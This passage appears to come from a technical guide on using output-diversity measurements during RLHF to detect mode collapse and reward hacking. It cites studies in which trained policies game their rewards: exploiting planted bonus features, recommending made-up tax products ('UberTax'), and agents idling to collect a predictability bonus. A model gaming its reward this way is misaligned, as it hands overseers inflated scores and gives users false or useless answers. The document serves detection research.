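Sixteen responses per prompt is a reasonable choice in both cases, though four might be better or much worse. To find out, a team can draw 64 responses from the reference model for each of several prompts and measure how much the score varies between subsets of 4, 8 and 16. A very small K also misses rare answers more often. If 10% of responses give a certain kind of answer, the chance of seeing it at least once is 81% with 16 responses but only 34% with four.

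### The noise band

Two samples from an unchanged model will not give exactly the same diversity score. Kaplan measured this noise with a *null test*, which compares two samples from the same model. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. A team can run the same test on the reference model before training starts. If the average difference is well outside the range expected from chance, something in the set-up probably differs between the two samples.

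During training, the width of the band comes from the standard deviation of the paired differences d_{i,t}:

95% band = ± 1.96 × standard deviation / √N

If the standard deviation were 0.10, the noise band would be about ±0.02 with 100 unrelated prompts and about ±0.05 with 16. A measured drop of 0.03 would be outside the band with 100 prompts but not with 16.

Pairing scores by prompt makes this band much narrower. If per-prompt scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 under both models and a correlation of 0.78, the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.10. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would raise that standard deviation to 0.21 and double the width of the band.

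A true fall of 0.03 will not always produce a measured fall of 0.03, because the reading is noisy. In this example, the reading falls below the band 85% of the time with 100 prompts but only 22% with 16. Kaplan reports the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors, or 0.028 with 100 prompts and 0.07 with 16 here. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many prompts.

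Diversity may have fallen even when the reading is inside the band. With 100 prompts and a reading of −0.01, the 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.026 to +0.006, so a fall of 0.026 remains plausible. Reporting that lower limit is more informative than reporting "no significant change".

Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints reduces noise further. Wang compared two training runs on the same 500 programming tasks. The difference between them was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task and 3.5 after averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints. These results measure correctness rather than diversity. Averaging over five checkpoints also delays an alarm, because the first checkpoint after a sudden fall in diversity lowers the average by only a fifth of the fall.

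The inference software can also change the readings. Kaplan's readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances, so it is safer to sample the reference model again whenever the server or its software changes.

### False alarms from repeated checks

A 95% band allows a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check. If diversity never changes and a team makes 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The table compares four alarm rules, assuming 100 prompts, a standard deviation of 0.10 and independent checks. The last two columns show how often each rule detects a lasting fall of 0.03 in diversity.

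| Alarm rule | False alarm in 20 checks | Detects the fall at the first check | Detects it by the third check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading outside ±0.02 | 64% | 85% | over 99% |
| Two consecutive readings outside ±0.02 | 4% | 0% | 83% |
| One reading outside ±0.03 | 5% | 49% | 87% |
| One reading outside ±0.02, repeated at once on 100 reserve prompts with the same result | 5% | 72% | 98% |

Requiring two consecutive breaches is simple, but it always delays the alarm by at least one checkpoint. Repeating the measurement on reserve prompts works better, with nearly the same false-alarm rate. It requires a second set of held-out prompts and an extra 1,600 responses after each breach, which adds little computation if breaches are rare.

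In practice, checks are not fully independent: if a team compares every checkpoint with the same stored sample from the reference model, any error in that sample affects every comparison. When the reference sample is as noisy as each checkpoint's sample, the chance of at least one breach in 20 checks falls to about 42%, but the chance of two consecutive breaches rises from 4% to about 8%. The wider band of ±0.03 keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5% however the checks are related. Drawing more responses from the reference model reduces the shared error. For metrics that depend on K, the team should score those extra responses in sets of 16 and average the results.

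Every additional metric or task group adds checks. Five task groups at 20 checkpoints make 100 checks for a single metric, and with independent 95% bands at least one false alarm is almost certain. It makes sense to use one metric per group for the alarm and the others only to interpret it. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test to several models on the same questions. This extension is more useful for reviewing a finished run than for an alarm, which requires a decision at each checkpoint.

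### Separate thresholds for separate tasks

The noise band shows only whether diversity has changed. Diversity usually changes during RLHF, even in a healthy run, so an alarm at the edge of the band would go off in most runs. A more useful threshold adds the noise margin to the fall the team will accept. If a team accepts a fall of 0.05 and uses the margin of 0.03, the alarm goes off when the reading drops below −0.08. Both numbers are illustrative, and a team would base its own on earlier runs that held-out judges rated highly.

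One threshold will not work for every task. The base model in Karouzos and colleagues' study scored 0.15 on algebra and 0.54 on stories, so a fall of 0.08 would remove more than half of the first score but only 15% of the second. A percentage threshold solves only part of the problem, because a large fall can be desirable on prompts with one right answer.

If a model answers a question correctly half the time and gives a different wrong answer each time it is wrong, two responses have a 75% chance of giving different answers. When the model is right 90% of the time, that chance is 19%, so diversity has dropped by about three-quarters only because the model makes fewer errors.

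Scoring only correct responses, as Karouzos and colleagues did for code, keeps differences among incorrect responses from counting as diversity. This can change the baseline a great deal. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, their base model's embedding distance was 0.41 over all responses but 0.12 over programs that passed the tests. A monitor should compare only prompts on which both the policy and the reference model gave at least two correct responses. Otherwise, the average would include more of the harder prompts as the policy improves.

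Open-ended prompts have no such filter, and losing a kind of good answer there usually matters, so the accepted fall should be smaller. With a reference score of 0.54 on stories, an accepted fall of 10% and a margin of 0.03, the alarm goes off below about 0.46. On algebra, the base model scored 0.12 among correct responses. A team might accept a fall of 50% and, if the readings are less noisy, use a margin of 0.01, which puts the alarm at about 0.05. These percentages and margins are again illustrations.

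## How much narrowing is normal

An alarm threshold has to allow for the fall in diversity that a healthy run produces. Published runs don't give a single figure for that fall: during reinforcement learning, semantic diversity fell sharply in some models that improved and rose in others. Much of the narrowing between a base model (one with pretraining only) and a finished assistant can happen before reinforcement learning starts.

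### A large loss on summaries

The most direct evidence on RLHF with a learned reward model comes from Kirk and colleagues (2023), who trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts. They used data from Stiennon and colleagues, including about 64,000 human comparisons for the reward model, and ran PPO with a KL penalty weight of 0.05. They then compared the RLHF policy with the supervised model it started from.

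Per-prompt diversity fell a lot on both EAD and SBERT distance. Across-prompt diversity also fell, but by much less. NLI diversity showed no meaningful difference, either per prompt or across prompts. Quality improved over the same training. With GPT-4 as the judge, the policy beat the reference summaries more often than the supervised model did. A run can therefore succeed despite a large fall in per-prompt diversity. The same trends appeared across the tested sizes of OPT, an earlier family of models.

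One would expect a smaller loss of diversity across prompts on this task, because a summary has to follow its post. The small loss that remained suggests that the policy had developed a style it used whatever the post was about.

Kirk and colleagues tested whether the reward model alone explained that style by using the same reward model for best-of-16 sampling from the supervised model. Across-prompt diversity on EAD and SBERT was at least as high as the supervised model's, so they concluded that the reward model was not the only cause. The comparison is only suggestive, because best-of-16 moves the output distribution about 1.8 nats from the supervised model's, much less than a PPO run can.

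Kirk and colleagues' first tests on instruction following showed no meaningful differences in diversity between the supervised and RLHF models. They suspected that this result came from the metrics, which suit short outputs such as single sentences. RLHF models also tend to write longer answers, and most of the metrics change with length.

Another possible explanation is that imitating a single model had already removed much of the variety that RLHF would otherwise have removed. The models came from the AlpacaFarm project, whose supervised model was trained on answers from one OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Kirk and colleagues did not investigate this possibility, so their null result is weak evidence that RLHF leaves the diversity of chat answers intact.

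### Losses at each stage of training

Karouzos and colleagues were able to follow diversity through the whole of post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. They used 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters, whose developers released a checkpoint from every stage. Three routes lead from the same base model:

- **Think** models reason before they answer. Supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two teacher models, and DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
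- **Instruct** models answer directly. Their supervised fine-tuning started from the Think model's supervised checkpoint and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. DPO and reinforcement learning followed here too.
- **RL-Zero** models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning for Think and Instruct used verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. The results therefore show how an assistant's outputs can narrow, but not how much training against a learned reward model would narrow them.

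The paper expresses the diversity lost at each stage as a share of the base model's SBERT distance, averaged over 15 tasks. A monitor would instead compare a policy with the model at the start of the stage. The table gives both figures, with the second calculated from the average distances before and after each stage.

| Stage | Think, as a share of base diversity | Think, change from the incoming model | Instruct, as a share of base diversity | Instruct, change from the incoming model |
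|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −63% | −38% | +58% |
| DPO | −4% | −14% | −23% | −37% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | +13% | −5% | −9% |
| Base diversity remaining | 38% | | 34% | |

The two measures give opposite directions for one change. Instruct's supervised model is 38% less diverse than the base model, but it started from Think's supervised model, which had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. Instruct's own fine-tuning therefore raised diversity by more than half. DPO removed about a seventh of Think's remaining diversity, though this looks negligible as a share of base diversity.

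Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the two routes mainly to the training data. Two teachers produce a narrow range of answers, and a model that imitates them learns that range. This is plausible, but the Instruct stage had a different starting model as well as broader data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. They acknowledge that retraining a collapsed model may have contributed to the recovery. They also describe Think's larger loss of diversity as uniform across all 15 tasks, but in their results, after supervised fine-tuning, Instruct was the narrower model on WildBench, a set of real user requests, and on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey checkable instructions about their form.

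The paper also suggests that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty can partly undo the narrowing from DPO. Think's semantic diversity recovered a little, but Instruct's fell further under the same method. Neither route included a run with a penalty, so the penalty's effect is untested.

The RL-Zero models kept an average of 93% of the base model's diversity. This does not establish that reinforcement learning is harmless on its own, because a run that barely changes the policy's behaviour will preserve most of its diversity, and most of these models had also changed little in other ways. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they answered between 50% and 61% correctly, compared with 56% for the base model, and a judge model rated their stories about as good as the base model's.

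The paper also ranks rewards by how much they narrow the outputs, with rewards for passing code tests narrowing them most. That ranking looks fragile because a second RL-Zero run on code, with more training steps, had higher SBERT distances than the first on summaries, stories, instructions and contested questions. If code rewards were the main cause of the narrowing, more training on them should not have produced more diverse outputs.

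Karouzos and colleagues tested whether reasoning narrows the final answer. They made the Think models skip their reasoning and found that diversity hardly changed on most tasks. They conclude that diversity recovered on no task, but it largely did on Reddit summaries, where the final Think model's SBERT distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. Those summaries were much worse, however, beating the reference summaries 13% of the time, down from 38%. A policy can easily regain variety by producing bad answers, so a return to the old diversity score does not by itself mean the policy has improved.

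### Richer wording and more similar stories

Lexical and semantic diversity diverged most on creative writing prompts. From the base model to the final Think model, lexical diversity (EAD) rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic diversity (SBERT distance) fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A team that monitored only lexical diversity would have reported that the stories had become more than three times as varied, and would have missed the loss of nearly two-thirds of their semantic diversity.

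NLI diversity fell only from 1.16 to 1.12, so the stories still made different claims even though their embeddings were close together. Sampling settings explain little of the rise in EAD. The base model scored 0.36 at its own recommended settings, still less than half the final model's score.

This narrowing came with a large gain in quality, at least according to GPT-4.1 mini, which chose the final Think model's stories over the base model's in 97% of comparisons. The base model is easy to beat because it has had no training in following a writing prompt. The result also doesn't show that the stories had to become more alike to improve.

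Almost all of these changes came before reinforcement learning, the last stage. During reinforcement learning, Think's EAD on stories fell only from 0.83 to 0.80 and its SBERT distance from 0.205 to 0.199. Across the 15 tasks, the two metrics swapped directions. EAD fell on 12 tasks and SBERT distance rose on 13, the opposite of what GX-Chen and colleagues saw with a learned reward. A pattern from one stage of training may therefore not hold in the next.

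### Diversity lost along with wrong answers

To separate variety among good answers from variety among mistakes, Karouzos and colleagues calculated SBERT distance twice on six tasks with checkable answers, first over all 16 responses to a prompt and then over the correct ones alone. If D_all and D_correct are the two distances,

share of the loss among correct answers = (fall in D_correct) / (fall in D_all)

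A share near 100% means that the acceptable answers became more alike, while a share near zero means that diversity fell mainly because wrong answers disappeared. The table shows this ratio for the base and final Instruct models beside the shares the paper reports. MBPP, like HumanEval, is a set of short programming problems.

| Task | D_all, base → Instruct | D_correct, base → Instruct | Ratio of the two falls | Share in the paper |
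|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% for mathematics |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

The paper's figures are lower than those from simple division, much lower on MBPP, probably because the paper averages over prompts or models differently. The tasks rank in the same order either way, and that ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

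The base model's scores explain most of that order. On IFEval, its correct responses were almost as varied as all its responses, so removing the failures could hardly reduce diversity, and nearly all of the fall had to come from responses that followed the instructions. On HumanEval, the base model's failed programs varied greatly, while its passing programs were already fairly similar. Syntax-tree distance among passing programs follows a similar pattern, staying at 0.59 on HumanEval but falling from 0.93 to 0.69 on MBPP.

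The paper does not restrict these averages to problems that both models solved at least twice, so small differences in D_correct are hard to interpret.

Instruct's results on GSM8K show why it is useful to measure correct responses separately within a run. During reinforcement learning, SBERT distance over all responses fell from 0.141 to 0.078, or 45%, the largest relative fall on any task at that stage. Fewer mistakes don't explain the fall, because accuracy rose only from 77% to 80% and the distance among correct responses fell by the same amount, from 0.137 to 0.074. The policy was converging on one way of writing out a correct solution. Part of the fall reversed an increase in diversity from DPO, the stage just before.

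An overall diversity score can also miss narrowing among correct solutions. The RL-Zero model with extra training on code learned to solve about two-thirds of the HumanEval problems. Its SBERT distance was slightly higher than the base model's across all programs (0.44 compared with 0.41) but lower among passing programs (0.07 compared with 0.12). The correct solutions therefore seem to have narrowed, although the two models solved different sets of problems, which limits the comparison.

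Even though each mathematics problem has one right answer, losing alternative solutions matters if users sample several solutions and take the most common answer. On GSM8K, a majority vote over 16 samples raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the final Think model's by 0.4. Most of that difference may not come from diversity, because Think was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve. A fairer comparison uses two models that both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. Voting added 15 points for the model with twice the diversity among correct answers and 7 points for the other. This is only one pair of models, but the paper reports the same pattern in its other mathematics tasks.

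### The dispute over RLHF as the cause

The idea that RLHF in particular causes mode collapse owes much to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 online post by the pseudonymous writer janus. When asked for a random whole number up to 100, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, while the older davinci model did so much less. The post linked this to RLHF, but OpenAI then disclosed that it had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples, without reinforcement learning.

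A reply reported that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, did not collapse onto 97 when given the same prompt. In those tests, the supervised model collapsed more than the RLHF model. On some other prompts, the base model had the most predictable output of the three.

Neither side had strong evidence. Both relied on a handful of prompts, mainly requests for a number, and the entropy of those answers is a poor measure of whether a model's stories or poems all sound the same. The original comparison also used the wrong baseline. It compared text-davinci-002 with davinci, but text-davinci-002 was built on code-davinci-002, so some of the apparent effect of fine-tuning could have been a difference between the two base models.

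Kirk and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that RLHF itself can narrow outputs, because their baseline was the model that entered reinforcement learning. It does not show that RLHF is the main cause of narrowing in every assistant. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier studies that found the steepest loss of diversity at DPO in story writing, at the reward stage in creative tasks and at supervised fine-tuning in reasoning. In their own experiments, two training routes from the same base model lost the most diversity at different points.

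Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (*What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, 2026) tested whether a one-sided training signal would narrow answers under different training methods. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, in which each option reflects one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. The training data always favoured the same side. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF all made that side dominant in the models' default answers. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning chose it on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data.

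The RLHF in this experiment was unusual. Because there were only a few possible answers, Dierking and colleagues calculated the expected reward exactly instead of estimating it from samples, so the results reflect the objective more than the noise of an ordinary PPO run. The training was also designed to produce a preference for one side. The experiment still shows that this kind of narrowing does not require reinforcement learning.

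It also showed that as training went on, the models became worse at taking the other side, even when a prompt explicitly told them to. A standard diversity check would miss this loss. Two models can give equally uniform answers to a neutral question while only one of them can still argue the alternative on request, and drawing more samples from the neutral prompt would not tell them apart.

The evidence as a whole doesn't support attributing the loss of diversity to one stage. How much diversity a model loses at each stage seems to depend on how one-sided the training signal is and how much diversity the model still has when the stage begins. A policy that narrows very little during RLHF may have had little diversity left when RLHF started.

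### Models that start out too varied

A fall in diversity can also be a correction. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares a model's variety with that of people responding to the same prompt, using the ratio

R = (chance that two model responses match) / (chance that two human responses match)

The model is less varied than people when R is above 1 and more varied when R is below 1. Suppose people split 70 to 30 between two answers, so two random people agree 58% of the time. Two samples from a model that splits 90 to 10 agree 82% of the time, so R is 0.82/0.58, or 1.41. A model that splits 50 to 50 has an R of 0.86 and is too diverse, because it gives the minority answer more often than people do.

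The researchers tested four instruction-tuned models, two Gemma and two Qwen. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers were far less varied than the public's. On programming problems, where the researchers compared answers by syntax-tree similarity instead of exact matches, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. The Qwen models were more varied than human programmers, and the Gemma models were less varied.

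Further supervised fine-tuning on human responses moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions. On the surveys, all four models came within 10% of the human level after roughly 3,000 examples. Smaller datasets could cause a substantial collapse, even without a reward model or reinforcement learning. The one model that had started close to human diversity narrowed to an R of 2.2 on one survey before it recovered.

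In the code comparison, all the human programs had passed their tests, but the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may therefore come from programs that do not work, as with the base model on HumanEval. The survey results don't have this problem because survey questions have no wrong answers.

None of these experiments included reinforcement learning, but their results affect how to interpret a fall in diversity during RLHF. If the reference model starts at an R of 0.7, moderate narrowing brings it closer to human variety. If it starts at 2, the same narrowing takes it further away. A team that has several human responses to each prompt can calculate R for its reference model before training, using the same similarity measure for the human and model responses. For prompts without human responses, the team can measure how much diversity has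 changed, but not whether the starting level was right.

### Measuring from the model that enters reinforcement learning

For monitoring, the relevant baseline is the model at the start of reinforcement learning. The table lists the available figures for per-prompt SBERT distance over that stage.

| Run | Reward | Change during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Kirk and colleagues | Learned | Large fall |
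| Chat prompts, GX-Chen and colleagues | Learned | −12% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks | Verifiable | −9% on average, from −45% to +5% on single tasks |
| Olmo 3 Think, 15 tasks | Verifiable | +13% on average, from −3% to +54% on single tasks |

The first two rows are the better guide for RLHF, but they are only two runs on different tasks. The Olmo figures may understate how much diversity is lost when training with a learned reward, because a learned reward rarely scores two good answers equally. None of these percentages is a safe limit to copy, but they show that a fall of around a tenth is unremarkable and that much larger falls occur on single tasks in models that improved.

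Percentages also exaggerate changes when diversity is already low. Think's 54% gain was on news summaries, where SBERT distance rose from 0.059 to 0.091. The final model was still far narrower than the base model, which scored 0.279 on that task.

An alarm can be useless if its threshold is based on the wrong model's score. The example threshold of 0.46 for stories came from the base model's score, but the Think model scored only 0.205 at the start of reinforcement learning. That alarm would have gone off before the first update and stayed on throughout. With 0.205 as the baseline, the same accepted fall of 10% and margin of 0.03 give a threshold of 0.15, and the final score of 0.199 is well above it. The base model is still worth measuring once, to show how much variety supervised fine-tuning and DPO have already removed. No setting in the reinforcement learning run is likely to restore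 all of that variety.

The score should also cover only responses good enough to use. On open-ended prompts, where no program can check correctness, a held-out judge can roughly filter the responses by rejecting any below a set standard, such as the median rating of the reference model's responses. The standard has to stay the same at every checkpoint, and the team should record how many responses meet it. If diversity among acceptable responses holds steady while their number falls, the policy is getting worse without getting narrower. If their number rises while they become more alike, the policy is improving but losing variety, and the team has to decide how much variety the task needs.

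## Whether falling diversity warns of overoptimisation in time

A fall in diversity is a useful warning only if it comes before quality drops, and only if it is less common in runs where quality keeps rising. For RLHF with a learned reward model, the evidence on both points is weak. One small study could partly forecast reward hacking on individual prompts, but on two of its three measures of wording, more repetitive text went with less hacking. The longest reported lead times are for warnings of collapse in training on verifiable rewards.

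### What a test has to include

Testing an early warning requires knowing when the failure occurred. For overoptimisation, the natural choice is the training step at which gold reward peaks, which a team can identify only afterwards from a held-out judge's scores. The alarm may use only what the team knew at the time, so the team has to fix the rule before the run and, at each step, apply it only to data from that step or earlier.

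The lead time can depend on how the team defines failure. Suppose a held-out judge scores the checkpoints at steps 300, 400, 500, 600 and 700 at 0.61, 0.62, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.47, and a diversity alarm goes off at step 500. If failure means the peak in the score, it happens at step 400 and the lead time is −100 steps. If failure means a score at least 0.05 below the earlier best, it happens at step 600 and the lead time is +100 steps. Gold reward is fairly flat around its peak, so noise in the judge's scores can easily shift the measured peak by a checkpoint or two. The second definition is less sensitive to this noise, but the team has to set the margin before checking when the alarm went off.

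The test also needs runs that did not fail, because diversity falls in many healthy runs too. Suppose diversity drops below the threshold at around step 200 in every run, and gold reward peaks at around step 600 in the five runs that fail. The alarm goes off about 400 steps before the peak in all five, but it also goes off in every healthy run, and an alarm that always went off at step 200 would do just as well. A diversity alarm has to do better than a fixed number of steps, and better than a limit on KL divergence, which trainers already log.

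*Recall* and *precision* measure how well an alarm works. Recall is the share of failures that the alarm caught, and precision is the share of alarms that preceded a failure. An alarm that goes off constantly has perfect recall but poor precision.

### Dating the start of reward hacking

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly when reward hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by planting a flaw in the reward themselves. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on instruction-following tasks and health questions, while a larger language model graded each answer against written criteria. A second judge looked for one planted feature, such as particular words or self-praise, and added a bonus when it found it:

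proxy reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus, where the bonus is 0 or 1

This setup is closer to RLHF than most recent work on reward hacking because its grader is a language model rather than a program. However, the grader was not trained on human comparisons for these tasks.

Wang and colleagues define the onset as the first step at which two quantities, each smoothed over neighbouring steps, have both reached their thresholds. The first is the gap between the average proxy reward and the average clean score. With this bonus, a gap of 0.1 means that a fifth of the answers earn it. The second is the percentage of high-scoring answers that contain the planted feature. Because any single pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs, took the most common step as the onset and reported the range.

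| Planted feature | Task | Onset (step) | Range over the 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Health questions | 68 | 68–79 |
| Particular words | Health questions | 91 | 91–95 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 115–161 |
| Particular format | Instructions | 301 | 301–443 |
| Self-praise | Health questions | 460 | 460–466 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 478–492 |

Two other combinations of feature and task produced no hacking during training.

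In two of these six runs, hacking began before a monitor that samples every 100 steps would have taken its first reading. The share of answers with the planted feature rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset in every run except the one with the format bonus. In that run, the onset is uncertain by 142 steps, so a lead time shorter than that would mean little.

These dates mark when the policy started to exploit the bonus, which may not be when quality peaked. After that point, the clean score fell in some runs and levelled off in others. The clean score was also part of the training reward, so it is not a held-out judge. A test of overoptimisation would need a separate judge and the date when quality peaked according to that judge.

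Wang and colleagues also built a language-model agent that estimates the onset from a run's log without seeing the clean scores. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average. In two runs it placed the onset slightly before the reference step (86 instead of 91, and 454 instead of 460), but this is not advance warning, because the agent had compared early answers with late ones. Simpler monitors that judged each step separately found no hacking in three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the false-alarm rate cannot be estimated from this comparison.

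Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) define onset more simply in *SimHack*, as the first step where at least half of the sampled responses hack. They trained models on coding problems with known loopholes in the tests, so their rewards were verifiable. Onset varied a lot between runs with identical settings. When they used five runs to predict the median onset of five repeats, the prediction was off by 24% on average. A lead time measured in one run is therefore a poor guide to the next, even if only the random seed changes.

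A threshold of half of all responses is also late. In the earlier example with four types of response, entropy drops below its starting level when the exploit reaches about 45% of responses. An alarm triggered by that drop would count as early under this definition, even though quality had been falling since the first update.

### Forecasting reward hacking from one checkpoint to the next

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) is the closest test on RLHF itself. It studied policies about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, most of them trained with PPO against a learned reward model. A model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 10. For each of 64 prompts, Abahana compared the answers from consecutive checkpoints, which gave 1,920 transitions in total.

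A transition counts as reward hacking if the reward model's score rises and the Anthropic judge's score falls. In one example, a user asked about tax software. The earlier answer named two real products, H&R Block and TurboTax, and the later one recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The reward rose from −0.38 to −0.20, while one judge's score fell from 6 to 2 and the other's from 7 to 4. A policy can fail this way without its outputs becoming less varied.

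By this definition, 127 transitions (6.6%) were reward hacking. The share was highest, at 14.5%, in PPO runs without a KL penalty or any other safeguard. It was 0.8% at penalty weights of 0.005 and 0.01, but 9.4% at 0.03. Because the share did not fall steadily as the penalty grew, much of the difference between these runs may be due to chance.

Abahana then fitted a logistic regression to forecast hacking from measurements taken before the transition. These measurements were the reward, the judges' scores, the reward model's uncertainty, KL divergence, response length, distinct-1, distinct-2 and the repetition of three-word phrases. Abahana trained the regression on 70% of the transitions and tested it on the rest. Its ROC-AUC was 0.821, which means that it gives a randomly chosen hacking transition a higher risk than a randomly chosen harmless one about 82% of the time.

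That sounds good, but precision was only 0.167, with a recall of 0.789. The test set had about 576 transitions, of which 6.6% were hacking, so these rates imply the following counts:

| | Hacking followed | No hacking followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 30 | 150 | 180 |
| No alarm | 8 | 388 | 396 |
| Total | 38 | 538 | 576 |

The forecast caught 30 of 38 hacking cases but also raised 150 false alarms, five for every correct one. False alarms outnumbered correct ones mostly because hacking was rare. The regression wrongly flagged 28% of harmless transitions, which outnumbered hacking ones 14 to 1. If 14.5% of transitions were hacking, and the recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, about a third of the alarms would be correct.

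A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had nearly the same ROC-AUC (0.813) but flagged only about 17 transitions. Of those flags, 4 were correct, and the model missed 34 cases. ROC-AUC measures only how well a model ranks the transitions, not whether a particular alarm threshold is usable.

Abahana recommends using the forecasts to decide which answers to examine more closely, and the counts support that use. The 180 flagged cases include 30 instances of hacking, compared with about 12 in a random selection of the same size. Stopping a run because of an alarm would be a mistake, because five in six are false. Each forecast also covers only the next evaluated checkpoint. In the runs without a KL penalty, the trainer saved a checkpoint every 200 steps, but the study does not measure how long before a run's decline the first alarm came.

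### What the forecast says about diversity

Each regression coefficient shows how the forecast changed with one measurement when the others stayed the same. The last column gives the number that multiplies the odds of hacking when that measurement rises by one standard deviation.

| Measurement before the transition | Coefficient | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic judge's score | +0.96 | × 2.6 |
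| Response length | +0.48 | × 1.6 |
| Distinct-1 | +0.45 | × 1.6 |
| Reward model's score | −0.43 | × 0.65 |
| Repeated three-word phrases | −0.34 | × 0.71 |
| Distinct-2 | −0.29 | × 0.75 |
| KL divergence | −0.28 | × 0.76 |

A collapse alarm works only if less varied text signals a higher risk of hacking. Of the three measures, only distinct-2 showed that relationship. Higher distinct-1 and lower repetition, both signs of more varied wording, were associated with more hacking. If distinct-1 and distinct-2 each fell by one standard deviation and repetition rose by one, the forecast log-odds of hacking would change by −0.447 + 0.285 − 0.339 = −0.50. The odds would therefore fall by about 40%, even though the text had become less varied.

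This is evidence against a simple lexical alarm, but it doesn't show that varied wording causes hacking, and Abahana warns against reading the coefficients' signs causally. Distinct-1 and distinct-2 usually rise and fall together, so a regression can give them coefficients with opposite signs for reasons that would not recur in new data. The random forest gave the two measures an importance of about 0.10 each, below the judge's score, KL divergence, the reward and length.

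A bigger reason for caution is that the study computed these measures on one response at a time, so they describe variety within an answer. A policy that gives the same richly worded paragraph every time would score well on all three measures. Per-prompt diversity, which compares several answers to the same prompt, may behave quite differently, and so may embedding distance.

Part of the forecast's success may also come from how the study defines hacking. A transition counts only if the judge's score falls and the reward rises, and an answer that starts with a high judge score and a low reward has more room for both changes. If the judge's score was high partly by luck, the next one will probably be lower even if the policy hasn't changed. The coefficients for the judge's score and the reward have the signs this would produce, and the coefficient for the judge's score is the largest. Some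 of the 82% may reflect scores returning to their usual level rather than a policy about to exploit its reward.

The split between training and test data also makes the forecast look better. Abahana assigned transitions to the two sets at random, so the same prompts and runs appear in both. More than a quarter of all transitions (512) came from supervised and DPO models used for comparison, and none of those was hacking. A regression could improve its ROC-AUC by learning to recognise those models, without getting better at forecasting trouble in a PPO run. Abahana says the result measures discrimination within one collection of runs and does not show that the forecast would work on new prompts, reward models or training runs.

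### Failures hidden by averages

Most training dashboards plot one average per checkpoint. Abahana applied the same definition of hacking to checkpoint averages, and in 3 of 12 settings the averages showed no hacking although individual prompts did. In two of these settings, 19 of 256 and 12 of 128 transitions were hacking. The third is less persuasive because it depends on a single transition out of 128. The 95% confidence interval for the share of settings affected is 0 to 50%.

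In one run without a KL penalty, for example, the average reward fell and the average judge score rose between steps 600 and 1,000, the opposite of reward hacking. But on 12 of the 64 prompts, the reward rose while the judge's score fell. The averages did not show this because the other prompts outweighed those 12.

An average can also produce a false alarm. At a penalty weight of 0.005, one of two checkpoint comparisons counted as hacking, but only one of the 128 transitions behind them did. Tiny changes were enough to count as hacking because the definition includes practically any rise or fall. When Abahana required changes of at least 0.2, the number of hacking transitions fell from 127 to 86, and the checkpoint averages no longer showed any hacking.

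Averaging dilutes a diversity score in the same way. If 10 out of 100 prompts each lose 0.20 in embedding distance and the rest don't change, the average falls by 0.02, which is at the edge of the noise band calculated earlier for 100 prompts. A team could look at the largest falls instead, but if the noise for a single prompt has a standard deviation of 0.10, two or three in 100 unchanged prompts will appear to lose at least 0.20 by chance. The team would need to resample the prompts with the largest falls before treating them as local failures. Abahana found that 38 of the 64 prompts were hacked repeatedly, so it may be worth following the same prompts for the whole run.

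### Why entropy alone gives false alarms

The best-documented lead times come from *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), which studied language-model agents trained with GRPO. The main tests used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks carried out in text. A program rewarded the agent for finishing the task, with a small bonus for getting better at predicting what it would see next.

When every attempt in a group failed the task, their rewards differed mainly because of the bonus. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation magnified those small differences into full-sized updates. Agents learned to make their surroundings predictable by doing almost nothing new. In a replay of one collapsed model, 93% of its actions repeated the previous one, compared with 21% for a healthy model. The collapsed model completed no tasks, but only 0.5% of its actions were invalid, against 17%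 for the healthy model, so it would have scored better on a formatting check.

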